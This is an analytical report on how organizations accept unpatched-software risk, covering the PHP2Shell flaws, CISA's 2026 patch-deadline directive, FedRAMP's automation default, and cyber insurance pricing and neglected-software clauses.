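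No wave of mass break-ins had appeared by October 30, and on December 3 TechTarget was still asking whether the industry had overreacted (Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*). The small number of victims doesn't prove that the danger was small, because the quick response must have prevented some attacks. The decoys are better evidence, since nobody had patched them and attackers still rarely succeeded. Attackers may succeed more often in the future. The security firm Trail of Bits says it has an unreleased exploit that works on ordinary production servers, and anyone who builds a similar one will find many servers still vulnerable.

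### The cost of the response

No agency or company appears to have totaled the cost. Governments and companies, including Japanese banks, took hundreds of websites offline. According to Dowling's *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (2026), Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators spent the first day finding out whether they ran PHP at all. Deniz's team secured more than 300 websites in 24 hours. He credits an inventory tool he promotes, which already listed the version each server ran.

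The malware-analysis service VirusTotal identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. If each took half an hour to update at $50 an hour, the labor would cost about $130 million, not counting losses from downtime. Cisco's researchers estimate that about half of vulnerable systems may never get the patch, which would halve that cost. More updates were needed in November, when the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, another flaw was reported that reopened the same line of attack (Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*).

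Taking a website offline can be sensible even if no attack comes. If a day offline costs $5,000 and a break-in costs $2 million, taking the site offline saves money on average when the chance of a break-in that day is above 0.25%. For most websites the chance was probably far lower, but on October 21 their owners knew only that the flaws were critical, that details had leaked and that attackers were already trying to exploit them.

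### What the victims had accepted

| | FortiGate campaign | PHP2Shell |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Exposed management pages and weak passwords | Two flaws in a component that millions of servers share |
| CVE | None | Two |
| Main use of AI | Tools and plans for intrusions | Finding a way to exploit a problem the maintainers had suspected |
| Speed | About 15 devices a day for 39 days | First attempt four days before the patch |
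| Known victims | More than 600 devices in over 55 countries | About two dozen firewalls in four countries, by October 30 |
| Assumption that failed | Attackers won't bother with us | Nobody can turn this into an attack |

Amazon doesn't say whether any FortiGate owner had weighed the risk. Most had probably left the management page open because it was convenient. Anyone who did consider the risk was assuming they were too ordinary to attract an attacker, which is no protection when an attacker can try every exposed firewall. But owners who expected basic defenses to make such an attacker move on were right.

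The PHP maintainers came much closer to accepting a risk, although the foundation describes a stalled decision rather than a deliberate one. A fix would have taken a lot of work, and they knew of no way to exploit the problem, so p looked close to zero. That estimate depended on how much skilled work finding an exploit would take, and AI-assisted auditors found one in twelve days. Any risk acceptance based on "no known exploit path" has the same weakness. It should record how hard people looked, when, and with what tools. The organization should repeat the search when the tools improve.

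The maintainers were also taking a risk mostly on other people's behalf. Suppose the repair had cost $1 million in 2024. Spread over 5.1 million addresses, that is about 20 cents each, compared with $25 for the emergency update in the estimate above. The repair would have been worth it if the emergency it prevented had a 0.8% chance of happening, even if nobody ever broke in. This leaves out the websites that the repair might have broken, which was one of the maintainers' main worries. Website owners couldn't make the comparison because they didn't know about the problem. Insurers also fear shared flaws of this kind, since one flaw can hit many of their clients at once.

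At least 758,000 of the 5.1 million addresses, about 15%, ran versions of PHP that the project no longer updates. Their owners accepted every flaw later found in those versions, and the expected loss grows as AI makes flaws easier to find. The 24 firewalls may be a similar case, since Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* that they seem to have run an outdated operating system. An organization that accepts the risk of running unsupported software should therefore estimate how many serious flaws are likely to be found before the planned replacement date, because counting only the flaws known today understates the risk.

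## The US federal patching rule of June 2026

On June 10, 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) changed how US civilian agencies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first. It sets a deadline for each flaw based on the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and the flaws it treats as least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade. One question is whether attackers can automate the attack, so the effort an attack takes now affects how long an agency may leave a flaw unfixed.

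### Whom it binds and what it replaced

A binding operational directive is an order that civilian executive branch agencies must follow by law. It doesn't cover national security systems or certain systems run by the military and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't directly bind most contractors, but agencies must review their contracts to see whether they need changing, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. CISA encourages private companies to adopt the approach. The law firm Wiley warns in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) that people may misread the deadlines as a standard for every organization.

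The new directive replaces two older ones. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, from 2019, covered only systems reachable from the internet. It gave agencies 15 days to fix flaws rated critical under CVSS and 30 days for those rated high. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, from 2021, created the agency's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA could shorten these periods, and had set three-day deadlines for several listed flaws before the new directive, according to ExecutiveGov's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Push Federal Agencies Toward Faster Vulnerability Patching*.

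| Type of flaw | Default deadline under the older directives | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| On CISA's list, CVE number from 2021 or later | 2 weeks | 3 or 14 days |
| On CISA's list, CVE number from before 2021 | 6 months | 3 or 14 days |
| Not on the list, internet-facing, critical | 15 days | 3, 14 or 60 days |
| Not on the list, internet-facing, high | 30 days | 3, 14 or 60 days |
| Not on the list, internet-facing, medium or low | None | 3, 14 or 60 days |
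| Not on the list, not internet-facing | None | 60 days or the next major upgrade |

The second row matters most for a backlog of old flaws. If attackers began exploiting a flaw from 2018, an agency used to have six months to fix it, and now has at most two weeks.

CISA gives AI as one reason for the change, warning in the directive that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. CISA's announcement, reprinted in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*, also links the directive to a presidential order on AI. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit autonomously, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. The directive's cautious wording fits the record for the first half of 2026, when attackers exploited about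 as many flaws within a month of publication as before.

### The four questions

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines each question. CERT/CC is a security research center at Carnegie Mellon University.

A system is publicly exposed if untrusted people can reach it over a public network, wherever the machine is located. A flaw counts as exploited if it is on CISA's list. It is automatable if attackers can reliably automate reconnaissance (finding targets), weaponization (preparing the exploit), delivery and exploitation. The attacker's control is total if they can control everything the vulnerable software does or read all the information on the system, and partial otherwise.

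CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for each CVE, and each agency has to work out whether its own systems are exposed.

The automation question comes from Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method CERT/CC published in 2019 as an alternative to numerical scores. In SSVC, an analyst answers a few questions and follows a decision tree to an action. The answers stay visible and show why a flaw got its priority, whereas a CVSS score of 7.5 can come from several combinations of metrics.

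The time needed to write the first exploit doesn't affect the answer to the automation question. A flaw is automatable if an expert spends six months on an exploit that then works everywhere without supervision, but not if a person has to spend even an hour tailoring the exploit to each victim. In the attacker's rule, the question therefore mostly concerns the part of m, the per-target cost, that the attacker spends getting in. It doesn't cover the later step of turning access into money, so a flaw can be fully automatable and still unprofitable to attack.

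*Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04* (Netzer, 2026) lists two inputs that SSVC users commonly include but the directive leaves out. One is whether someone has published exploit code for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet. That omission matters less as exploits become cheaper to write. The other is how important the system is to the agency's work. Without it, a payroll database and a server that displays the cafeteria menu get the same deadline if their answers to the directive's four questions match. From those answers, an agency learns a lot about p in the defender's rule, a little about L and nothing about c, the cost of the patch.

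### The sixteen combinations

The table shows the deadline for each of the sixteen possible combinations of answers to the four yes-or-no questions. "Check" means the agency must also examine the system for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

| On CISA's list? | Publicly exposed? | Control gained | Deadline if not automatable | Deadline if automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
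| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and check | 3 days and check |

Butera's summary, that three or more "yes" answers mean a three-day deadline, matches the table if total control counts as a "yes". Other accounts differ from it. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) gives three days and a check to every listed flaw that allows total control, but the table gives 14 days if the system isn't exposed and the attack isn't automatable. Tenable also limits the lowest tier to flaws with no "yes" answers, although that tier can include a flaw that allows total control. Netzer's text applies the three-day deadline to flaws that meet all four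 conditions, but her copy of the table correctly shows five combinations with that deadline.

The deadline may move later if an agency takes the system off the internet, or earlier if CISA adds the flaw to its list.

### What happens when a flaw becomes automatable

Suppose a file server inside an agency's network has a flaw that would give an attacker total control. Outsiders can't reach the server, nobody has reported an attack, and a person would have to adapt the exploit to each target. The agency can wait until the server's next major upgrade, which might be two years away. If AI agents learn to adapt the exploit reliably on their own, the answer to the automation question becomes "yes" and the deadline becomes 60 days, even though the server, the flaw and the possible harm haven't changed.

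If the same server faced the internet, the change would cut the deadline from 14 days to 3. A "yes" on automation shortens the deadline in six of the table's eight rows. The deadline stays at 14 days for listed flaws that give partial control of an unexposed system, and at 3 days for listed flaws that give total control of an exposed one.

Under the defender's rule, the expected loss while a flaw stays open is roughly the daily probability of a successful attack, times the loss, times the number of days. Cutting the deadline from 14 days to 3 would therefore offset a 4.7-fold rise in the daily probability, and cutting it from two years to 60 days would offset a rise of about 12-fold. Automation might raise the probability by more than that or by much less.

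### An official license to tolerate

Under CISA's lowest tier, agencies fix a flaw the next time the system receives "a scheduled major upgrade or rebuild". The tier has no limit in days, so if that work is planned for 2029, the flaw can stay open until then.

This tier is also the largest. *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) reports CISA officials' estimate that, at one large civilian agency, more than 60% of vulnerability instances could wait for the next upgrade and 1% had a three-day deadline. An instance is one flaw on one machine, so a flaw on 10,000 laptops counts 10,000 times. Large agencies have many laptops and office servers that outsiders can't reach, which raises the share that can wait. A company that mainly runs websites would probably have a much smaller share. AFCEA mistakenly presents the agency's percentages as covering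 the whole federal government.

The 2019 directive covered only exposed systems and the 2021 directive only listed flaws, so neither set a deadline for flaws in the new directive's lowest tier. But in its guidance on the 2019 directive, CISA said it hoped agencies would hold their internal systems to similar deadlines, which meant 15 days for a critical flaw. An agency that left an internal critical flaw open for a year was therefore falling short of what CISA wanted. The new directive allows that delay if the flaw isn't on the list and attackers can't automate the attack.

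Pavithran, the chief executive of a software company, writes in *Deferred, Not Ignored* (2026) that the directive gives organizations permission to leave most of their vulnerabilities unpatched if they can defend the decision. That describes the lowest tier well, and the permission has conditions that many private risk acceptances lack. A typical acceptance has a review date, perhaps a year away. Under the directive, the permission ends when CISA adds the flaw to its list, the system becomes exposed or the attack becomes automatable. An organization could easily add these three triggers to its own acceptances. It should also keep the review date, because none of the triggers covers a system that starts to hold more valuable data.

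### FedRAMP's default for cloud providers

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies cloud services for use by the US government. Six days after the directive, FedRAMP (2026) announced that providers would have to follow its own vulnerability rules from December 7, 2026, when agencies must start meeting CISA's deadlines. It had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification until March 7, 2027, under a correction plan that FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it.

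One of the rules requires providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence that attackers can't. CISA's directive uses the same criterion but doesn't specify what to assume when evidence is missing, as it often may be. CISA says it publishes this information for every CVE, but Carpenter (2026) notes in *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* that such data has not traditionally covered all of them. Wiley adds that organizations may find the information hard to verify.

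FedRAMP's default now requires a cloud provider to treat an attack as easy until it can show that some step needs a person. Organizations have usually done the opposite, treating an attack as difficult until somebody showed that it was easy, for example by publishing an exploit. CISA's table places a flaw in the lowest tier, which can wait until the next upgrade, only if the answer on automation is "no". A provider that applies the table with FedRAMP's default therefore needs evidence about each flaw it leaves until the next upgrade.

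The default makes sense even if most flaws without data are not automatable. Suppose patching within 60 days costs $500 more than waiting for the next upgrade, and an automatable flaw would add $5,000 to the expected loss during the wait. The provider should then patch early if the flaw has more than a 10% chance of being automatable. A smaller chance would be enough if the patch were cheaper or the system more valuable. For a system that costs $50,000 to take offline, the default would be too strict, and the provider would do better to pay an analyst to look for evidence.

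The rule's effect will depend on the quality of that evidence. The lack of a public exploit is poor evidence, as the PHP problem showed. Better evidence would be a specific step that attackers can't automate, with the reason they can't. For example, the attacker may need a password that differs on every system, or may need to be inside a locked building.

FedRAMP also lets providers reduce the risk from a flaw instead of fully fixing it, as long as attackers can no longer automate the exploit or reach the flaw from the internet. For example, a provider might put the vulnerable page behind a login. This helps when a patch would break something, but the protection has to last as long as the flaw does, and a later configuration change could remove it without anyone noticing.

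### Three days against a median of 43

CISA's deadlines are much shorter than the time organizations usually take to fix flaws. According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by two CISA officials in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days.

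The three-day deadline is about one-fourteenth of the 43-day median, the 14-day deadline is about a third of it, and the 60-day deadline is longer. The median probably understates how long fixes take, because it presumably covers only the flaws that organizations finished fixing. If they never finished fixing 74% of these flaws, the median for all of them can't be 43 days.

Federal agencies may do better than Verizon's sample, which includes many private companies. According to SecurityWeek, the number of listed flaws that federal agencies had left exposed for 45 days or more fell 72% from the start of the 2021 directive to 2023. That directive had no penalties for missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, so regular reporting may have been enough to speed agencies up. But fixing new flaws in three days is much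 harder than reducing the number left open for 45 days.

Butera told reporters that agencies should be able to meet the deadline, and that CISA chose three days over one partly for this reason. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list and now works at the security company runZero, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can do it and expects three-day deadlines to be frequent. Frequent deadlines are compatible with CISA's estimate of 1%, because an agency with a million open instances would have 10,000 of them in the three-day tier. CISA also added about seven flaws a week to its list in 2026. No single agency runs all the affected software, but a large one runs much of it and could face a new three-day deadline in most weeks.

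Carpenter notes that the three days are calendar days, so a period that starts on a Friday ends on a Monday. Many large organizations require a committee to approve changes to important systems, and a committee that meets weekly is too slow. An agency will need to approve emergency patches in advance or let a few people approve them at any hour.

The timeline is even tighter when the agency has to check for a break-in. CISA's recommended schedule, as Inside Privacy describes it, starts when the flaw joins the list. Staff should identify the affected systems within two hours. Within 24 hours, they should save evidence, including the contents of a machine's memory, which are lost when it loses power, and then install the patch. They should analyze the evidence on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third. CISA requires the check because a patch closes the hole but doesn't remove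 an intruder who is already inside.

Taking a system off the internet extends the deadline for only some flaws. If a flaw allows total control and attacks on it can be automated, disconnecting the system moves the deadline from 3 days to 60, but the deadline stays at 3 days if the flaw is on the list.

The benefit of fast patching depends on when attacks start. CISA's guidance on the 2021 directive states that attackers use 42% of exploited flaws on the day of disclosure, half within two days and 75% within 28 days. On those figures, patching after 43 days comes later than the first attack for at least three-quarters of exploited flaws, and patching after three days comes later for about half. VulnCheck's more recent data show a slower start, with a median of 80 days, so a three-day patch would come before the first attack more often. The first attack is usually on another organization, so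 a fast patch still protects those that attackers haven't reached.

As of early December 2026, the deadlines have not yet taken effect, so there is no record of whether agencies can meet them.

### The lag in CISA's list

A flaw joins CISA's list only if it has a CVE number, a clear fix, and reliable evidence that attackers have used it. CISA says it updates the list within 24 hours of learning of such evidence, so most of the delay comes earlier, while attacks go unnoticed or unconfirmed. The list is therefore short and trustworthy but incomplete. It lacked most of the newly exploited flaws that attackers used against VulnCheck's decoys in the first half of 2026. Wiley objects that the directive doesn't address flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no patch.

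The PHP flaws of October 2026 show the delay. On October 27, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a deadline of October 29, eight days after the patches and twelve days after the first recorded attempt to exploit them.

The objection was stronger against the 2021 directive, which set deadlines only for listed flaws. Under the new table, an automatable flaw that allows total control of an exposed system has a three-day deadline even if it is unlisted and no one has seen an attack. Listing it adds only the check for a break-in. The PHP flaws might not have qualified, though. Nearly every attempt against the decoy servers failed, so it would have been reasonable to rate the flaws "not automatable", and unlisted flaws with that rating get 14 days.

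The lag matters most inside the network, where an unlisted flaw whose exploitation can't be automated waits for the next upgrade. Listing the flaw shortens the deadline to 14 days. Many flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Windows machine probably belong to this group, because the attacker needs access to the machine first. Mythos Preview could already exploit some of them in laboratory tests. An agency that follows the table can leave such flaws open until somebody catches an attacker using one.

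Carpenter defends the emphasis on exposed systems because most exploitation happens there and attackers exploit flaws much less often once they are inside. That is plausible, and a regular Windows update would fix most of these flaws anyway. But the argument is based on attacks from a time when each additional exploit cost more. An organization can reduce the lag with little effort by answering "yes" to the exploitation question if a flaw is on either CISA's list or VulnCheck's longer one.

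### If almost everything becomes automatable

The automation question helps sort flaws only if some of them get a "no". If AI agents could reliably carry out all four steps for nearly every flaw, the last column of the table would apply to nearly all of them, and the lowest tier would be almost empty. At the agency CISA studied, more than 60% of instances would move from "next upgrade" to a 60-day deadline. An agency with the same mix and a million open instances would have over 600,000 more to fix within 60 days. The three-day tier would also grow, because three more combinations of answers would fall into it.

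The other questions would still separate the most urgent flaws from the rest, with deadlines of 3, 14 and 60 days. But all unlisted flaws on internal systems, which make up most of the backlog, would have the same 60-day deadline. Agencies would need another way to rank them. The importance of the affected system, which the directive leaves out, would be a good criterion because AI doesn't change it.

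AI is unlikely to make every flaw automatable soon, because the need for skilled labor isn't the only obstacle. A flaw also counts as automatable only if the automation is reliable, and even the best model failed on most flaws in the largest laboratory test.

| Step | What may prevent automation | Effect of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Attackers can't see from outside whether a target has the flaw | Small, unless the agent already has a foothold |
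| Weaponization | Each target needs its own version of the exploit | Large: this is mostly programming |
| Delivery | A person must open a file, or the attacker must be on the same network | Some for persuading people, little for physical access |
| Exploitation | Built-in defenses make the exploit fail | Moderate: models got past them in some tests, much less often than without them |

The last column is a matter of judgment. Answers that relied on weaponization being difficult, such as adapting the PHP exploit to each firewall version, seem most likely to go out of date. A "no" should last for years if it was given because an attacker has to be in the building.

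The published answer is only "yes" or "no", so readers can't tell these cases apart. A risk acceptance that depends on a "no" should record which step attackers couldn't automate, who made that judgment and when. If that step was writing or adapting the exploit, the organization should follow FedRAMP's default and treat the flaw as automatable until someone has tested it with current models.

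## Cyber insurance: premiums and clauses for unpatched software

CISA can order federal agencies to patch a flaw within three days. An insurer can't order its clients to patch, but it can charge them more, or pay less of a claim when the attacker got in through a flaw the client left unpatched. Cyber insurance usually covers investigating a break-in, restoring data, income lost while systems are down, ransoms, and legal claims from people whose data leaked. The reinsurer Munich Re estimates that cyber insurance premiums came to $15.3 billion worldwide in 2024, with 69% of that in North America (Recamara, *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate*).

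An organization with cyber insurance that chooses to leave a flaw unfixed has passed part of the loss L to its insurer. Whether this makes the choice more reasonable depends on how the insurer sets the premium and on the wording of the policy.

### How insurers build a premium

An insurer starts with frequency, the number of claims per policy each year, and severity, the average cost of a claim. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) calls these two figures the main drivers of changes in premiums. Their product is the expected cost of claims on one policy. If the insurer spends a share k of each premium on salaries, commissions and profit, the premium has to be

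premium = (frequency × severity) ÷ (1 − k)

Suppose 2% of clients make a claim each year, the average claim costs $200,000, and k is 40%. The expected cost is $4,000 and the basic premium is $6,667. If the insurer multiplies that by 1.5 for the client's size and 1.2 for its industry, then takes off 20% for good security, the premium comes to $9,600. These figures are illustrative.

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019), a study led by Sasha Romanosky of the research organization RAND, examined how insurers price cyber policies, using documents they file with US state regulators. *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (Schneier, 2017) quotes the study's summary, which found that the pricing formulas varied surprisingly in sophistication. Many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss, while others adjusted it for the client's assets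 or revenue, its industry and the terms of the policy. Only the more sophisticated formulas took account of the client's security controls.

The study describes a much smaller market than today's. Romanosky and colleagues put US premiums at about $2 billion a year in their slides, while Munich Re's figures imply $10.6 billion for North America in 2024. Insurers now have far more claims to learn from, so their formulas have probably improved.

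Cyber insurance prices are rarely public, but local governments sometimes publish theirs. Umatilla County's *Agenda Item for Administrative Meeting* (2025) includes a quote for the Oregon county, which has revenue of $84 million and 315 employees. The county would pay $27,800 a year for $1 million of cover, including a premium of $27,375. If the insurer expected to spend 60% of the premium on claims, it expected about $16,400 in claims a year, equivalent to an 8% annual chance of a $200,000 claim. That figure covers every way the county could suffer a loss, including fraud and staff mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate the risk from one unpatched server.

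### Questionnaires and outside scans

Insurers learn about a client's security mainly by asking. Chubb's long application form (2022) begins with the company's turnover by region, number of employees and share of sales made online. According to HeroDevs' *Cyber Insurance and End-of-Life Software* (2026), applications typically had 20 to 30 yes-or-no questions before 2022, and now have 40 to 60 and ask for documents as proof. Insurers also scan the client's internet-facing systems before agreeing to cover it, and some keep scanning while the policy runs. HeroDevs sells support for discontinued software, so it benefits if companies fear these checks.

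Scanning lets insurers respond to changes in what attackers exploit sooner than claims data does. Chubb's *Cyber Threat Intelligence* says the insurer monitors clients for the fewer than 1% of some 300,000 known vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. *Taking Responsibility in the Age of Non-Stop CVEs*, from Coalition, an insurer that also sells security services, says the company sent an average of 5.5 urgent alerts a month in 2024 and that 90% of its clients received none. But an outside scan can't find a flaw on an internal file server, and an alert doesn't change the price of a policy already in force.

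Some evidence suggests that unfixed flaws predict claims. HeroDevs cites a 2023 Coalition report in which clients with at least one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim, and those running discontinued software were three times as likely to have an incident. Firms that leave critical flaws open may also have weak passwords and poor backups, so fixing the flaws might not remove the whole difference.

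A wrong answer on an insurance application can cost more than a higher premium. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued a client that had wrongly certified its use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and the court voided the policy from its first day. Another insurer's form asked whether the applicant installed security patches within 30 days. If a company answers "yes" but its files contain year-long risk acceptances, those files are evidence that the answer was wrong. Light, Bloch and colleagues (2023) of the law firm Allens warn in *'A ticking time bomb'* that, even under a policy with no special clause for old flaws, a client may lose cover if it knew about a vulnerability and did not disclose it before renewing. Whoever fills in the application should therefore read the list of accepted risks first.

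### Why the price lags

None of the factors used to set a typical premium measures how much work an attack takes. If AI reduces that work, the premium changes only after attackers have hit more clients, those clients have made claims, and the insurer has factored the claims into its rates. Chubb's claims report describes insurance as a business in which premiums lag the cost of claims.

Suppose the share of clients making claims doubles from 2% to 4% and stays there, and the insurer sets each year's price from the average claims of the previous three years. The other figures match the example above, with 30% of the premium going to expenses and 10% to profit.

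| Year after the change | Frequency used in the price | Basic premium | Claims as a share of premium | Claims and expenses as a share of premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | $6,667 | 120% | 150% |
| 2 | 2.7% | $8,889 | 90% | 120% |
| 3 | 3.3% | $11,111 | 72% | 102% |
| 4 | 4.0% | $13,333 | 60% | 90% |

The insurer loses money for three years, and by the end it has undercharged each client by $13,333, a full year's premium at the correct rate. Real insurers also use judgment and add something for expected trends, so they would probably react faster.

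After ransomware attacks rose, insurers raised prices and tightened their requirements in 2021, following two years of growing losses. According to HeroDevs, the rating agency Fitch found that the average payment on a closed cyber claim rose from $145,000 in 2019 to $358,000 in 2020. Claims took about 73% of premiums in 2020, compared with an average of 42% from 2015 to 2019. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026 and the public model Fable in July, so on a similar schedule any effect on claims would reach prices in 2027 or 2028.

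### Chubb's neglected-software clause

Some insurers address unpatched flaws in the policy wording. Chubb introduced the most explicit version, the Neglected Software Exploit endorsement, in 2021. Its subsidiary Westchester describes the aim as rewarding good patching. The client has full cover for 45 days, after which the risk gradually shifts from the insurer to the client. Chubb (2021) says it allows 45 days because even well-run companies need time to test an update and may not be able to install it in the first week.

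Chubb's *Cyber Enterprise Risk Management Version 2.2* (2022), a form for UK clients, contains terms that apply when an attacker exploits a vulnerability in outdated or unpatched software. On "the first known date of exploitation", either the product's maker must have withdrawn it or stopped supporting it, or the vulnerability must be a CVE in the US National Vulnerability Database and the client must have gone a set number of days without applying an available "patch, fix, or mitigation technique".

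The schedule has five bands: 0 to 45 days, 46 to 90, 91 to 180, 181 to 365, and more than 365. For each band, Chubb fills in three blanks for the individual client. The excess is the first part of the loss, which the client always pays. Coinsurance is the percentage of the remaining loss that the client pays. The sublimit is the most Chubb will pay for losses of this kind. If the loss falls under several parts of the policy, the lowest sublimit applies.

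The band doesn't depend on how severe a flaw is or how hard it is to attack. After 46 days, a flaw that takes months of expert work to exploit is treated the same as one a beginner can exploit in an hour. So the clause doesn't rely on an estimate of attackers' effort that AI could make out of date. It also works for CVEs that the US database no longer scores, since the flaw only has to be listed there. It doesn't apply to weaknesses without a CVE, such as the exposed management pages in the FortiGate campaign.

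Some of the wording is unclear. The "first known date of exploitation" most naturally means the date somebody exploited the flaw on the client's own system. If it meant the first attack anywhere in the world, a client hit after two years could claim to be in the first band because criminals had attacked somebody else on day three. HeroDevs also points out that discontinued software may have no patch from which to count the days, so it isn't obvious which band applies. HeroDevs expects insurers to choose the harshest band and advises clients to get the answer in writing before they need it.

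An organization that can't install a patch may still be able to stop the clause's time period from running by following the maker's published workaround. It has a good argument that it has not neglected the flaw, because the clause refers to mitigation techniques as well as patches. The same wording can start the period earlier if the maker publishes a workaround before the patch.

### A worked loss

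Chubb's filled-in schedules are private. *Neglected Software Vulnerabilities and Their Costs* (2023), by the IT services company Power Up Boston, gives an example in which Chubb's limit is $1 million with no coinsurance for the first 45 days, then $500,000 with 5% coinsurance from day 46 to day 90. The later bands below are invented for illustration, although the last two limits match the 5% to 10% of full cover that Light and colleagues report for the longest delays. The excess is $10,000 in every band.

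| Days the patch was available | Coinsurance | Sublimit | Client's share of a $300,000 loss | Client's share of an $800,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 45 | 0% | $1,000,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 46 to 90 | 5% | $500,000 | $24,500 | $300,000 |
| 91 to 180 | 10% | $250,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| 181 to 365 | 25% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $700,000 |
| More than 365 | 50% | $50,000 | $250,000 | $750,000 |

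For the $800,000 loss on day 60, the client first pays the $10,000 excess. Its 5% share of the remaining $790,000 is $39,500, which leaves $750,500. Chubb pays $500,000 of that because of the sublimit, and the client pays the rest. Descriptions of the clause emphasize the coinsurance percentage, but in a large loss the sublimit accounts for most of what the client pays.

The client's share of the larger loss rises from $10,000 on day 45 to $300,000 on day 46.

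### What the clause does to the decision to patch

Insurance weakens a client's incentive to patch, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose a flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing the $800,000 loss in a year, and the patch costs $8,000 to install. Without insurance, the expected loss is $800, so the break-even multiplier is 10, meaning an attack would have to become 10 times as likely for patching to break even. If insurance covers everything above a $10,000 excess, the client's expected loss is only $10, and the break-even multiplier rises to 800.

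| Client's position | Client's own loss | Expected loss per year | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $800,000 | $800 | 10 |
| Full cover, first 45 days | $10,000 | $10 | 800 |
| Patch available 46 to 90 days | $300,000 | $300 | 27 |
| Patch available for more than a year | $750,000 | $750 | 11 |

The clause removes most of the moral hazard, so the client faces nearly the same decision as it would uninsured. If cheaper attacks raise the probability 20-fold, a client with full cover still has no financial reason to patch, but a client whose patch has been available for over a year does. The calculation leaves out harm that no policy covers, such as lost customers, so even a fully insured company has somewhat more reason to patch than the table suggests.

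A year-long risk acceptance passes through every band. If the approver assumed that insurance would pay, the L in the defender's rule was right for 45 days and too low after that. The record should list the uninsured loss for each band. In the example, an acceptance that made sense on day 30 may no longer do so on day 50, even though nothing about the attackers has changed.

### What clients and brokers object to

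Coalition is the most outspoken critic of such clauses, and it competes with the insurers that use them. Its July 2025 article describes two stricter versions. In one, the insurer's share of the claim falls gradually to zero. In the other, the insurer pays nothing if the flaw scored above 8.0 on CVSS and the client hadn't patched it within three weeks. Coalition counted 61,764 vulnerabilities scoring above 8.0, and about 60% of its clients had at least one. Only 732 of those vulnerabilities, or 1.2%, were on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

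A client with an unpatched-software clause loses cover only if an attacker uses one of the unpatched flaws, so the harmless 99% of its backlog doesn't affect its cover. It can first patch the flaws most likely to be attacked and accept reduced cover for the rest. This is difficult because nobody can reliably identify the dangerous flaws, even with EPSS. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, sees a starker choice between wasting effort on thousands of flaws that nobody will attack and risking a denied claim.

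Clients also object that the clause can apply to flaws they have never heard of. Light and colleagues explain that such restrictions usually depend on whether a patch existed, not on whether the client knew about the flaw. This is hard on a small firm that doesn't know its accounting package contains an old library. But if cover depended on knowledge, clients that never looked for flaws would be better covered than those that did.

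Insurers and clients may also dispute what caused a loss. If an intruder enters with a stolen password, as in most of Beazley Security's ransomware cases, and then uses an old Windows flaw to take over the network, the insurer may blame the flaw while the client blames the password. Light and colleagues note that such questions can be complex, so a client shouldn't assume that a claim will fail because the attacker used an old flaw at some point.

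It is hard to tell how common these clauses are. Light and colleagues wrote in 2023 that many standard policies limited cover for known vulnerabilities, commonly after 30 days. In 2025, Coalition wrote that outright exclusions were not widespread and that brokers had resisted them, but that several new ones had appeared within a month, mostly outside the US. Sliding scales like Chubb's may be more common than full exclusions, which would explain the difference.

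### Forty-five days and faster exploitation

A Chubb brochure cites CISA's figures on how quickly attackers exploit new flaws. By those figures, at least three-quarters of exploited flaws are attacked while the client still has full cover. The clause on unpatched software protects the insurer only against later attacks.

VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026 make the 45-day grace period look more reasonable, because attackers first used most of the newly exploited flaws more than a month after publication. But attacks that began within the first month grew fastest. If the patch came out on the day of publication, all of that growth falls within the grace period, so Chubb would bear the full cost of the extra attacks. Both data sets record the first attack on anyone, which usually comes before any attack on a given client, so they understate how many losses fall outside the 45 days.

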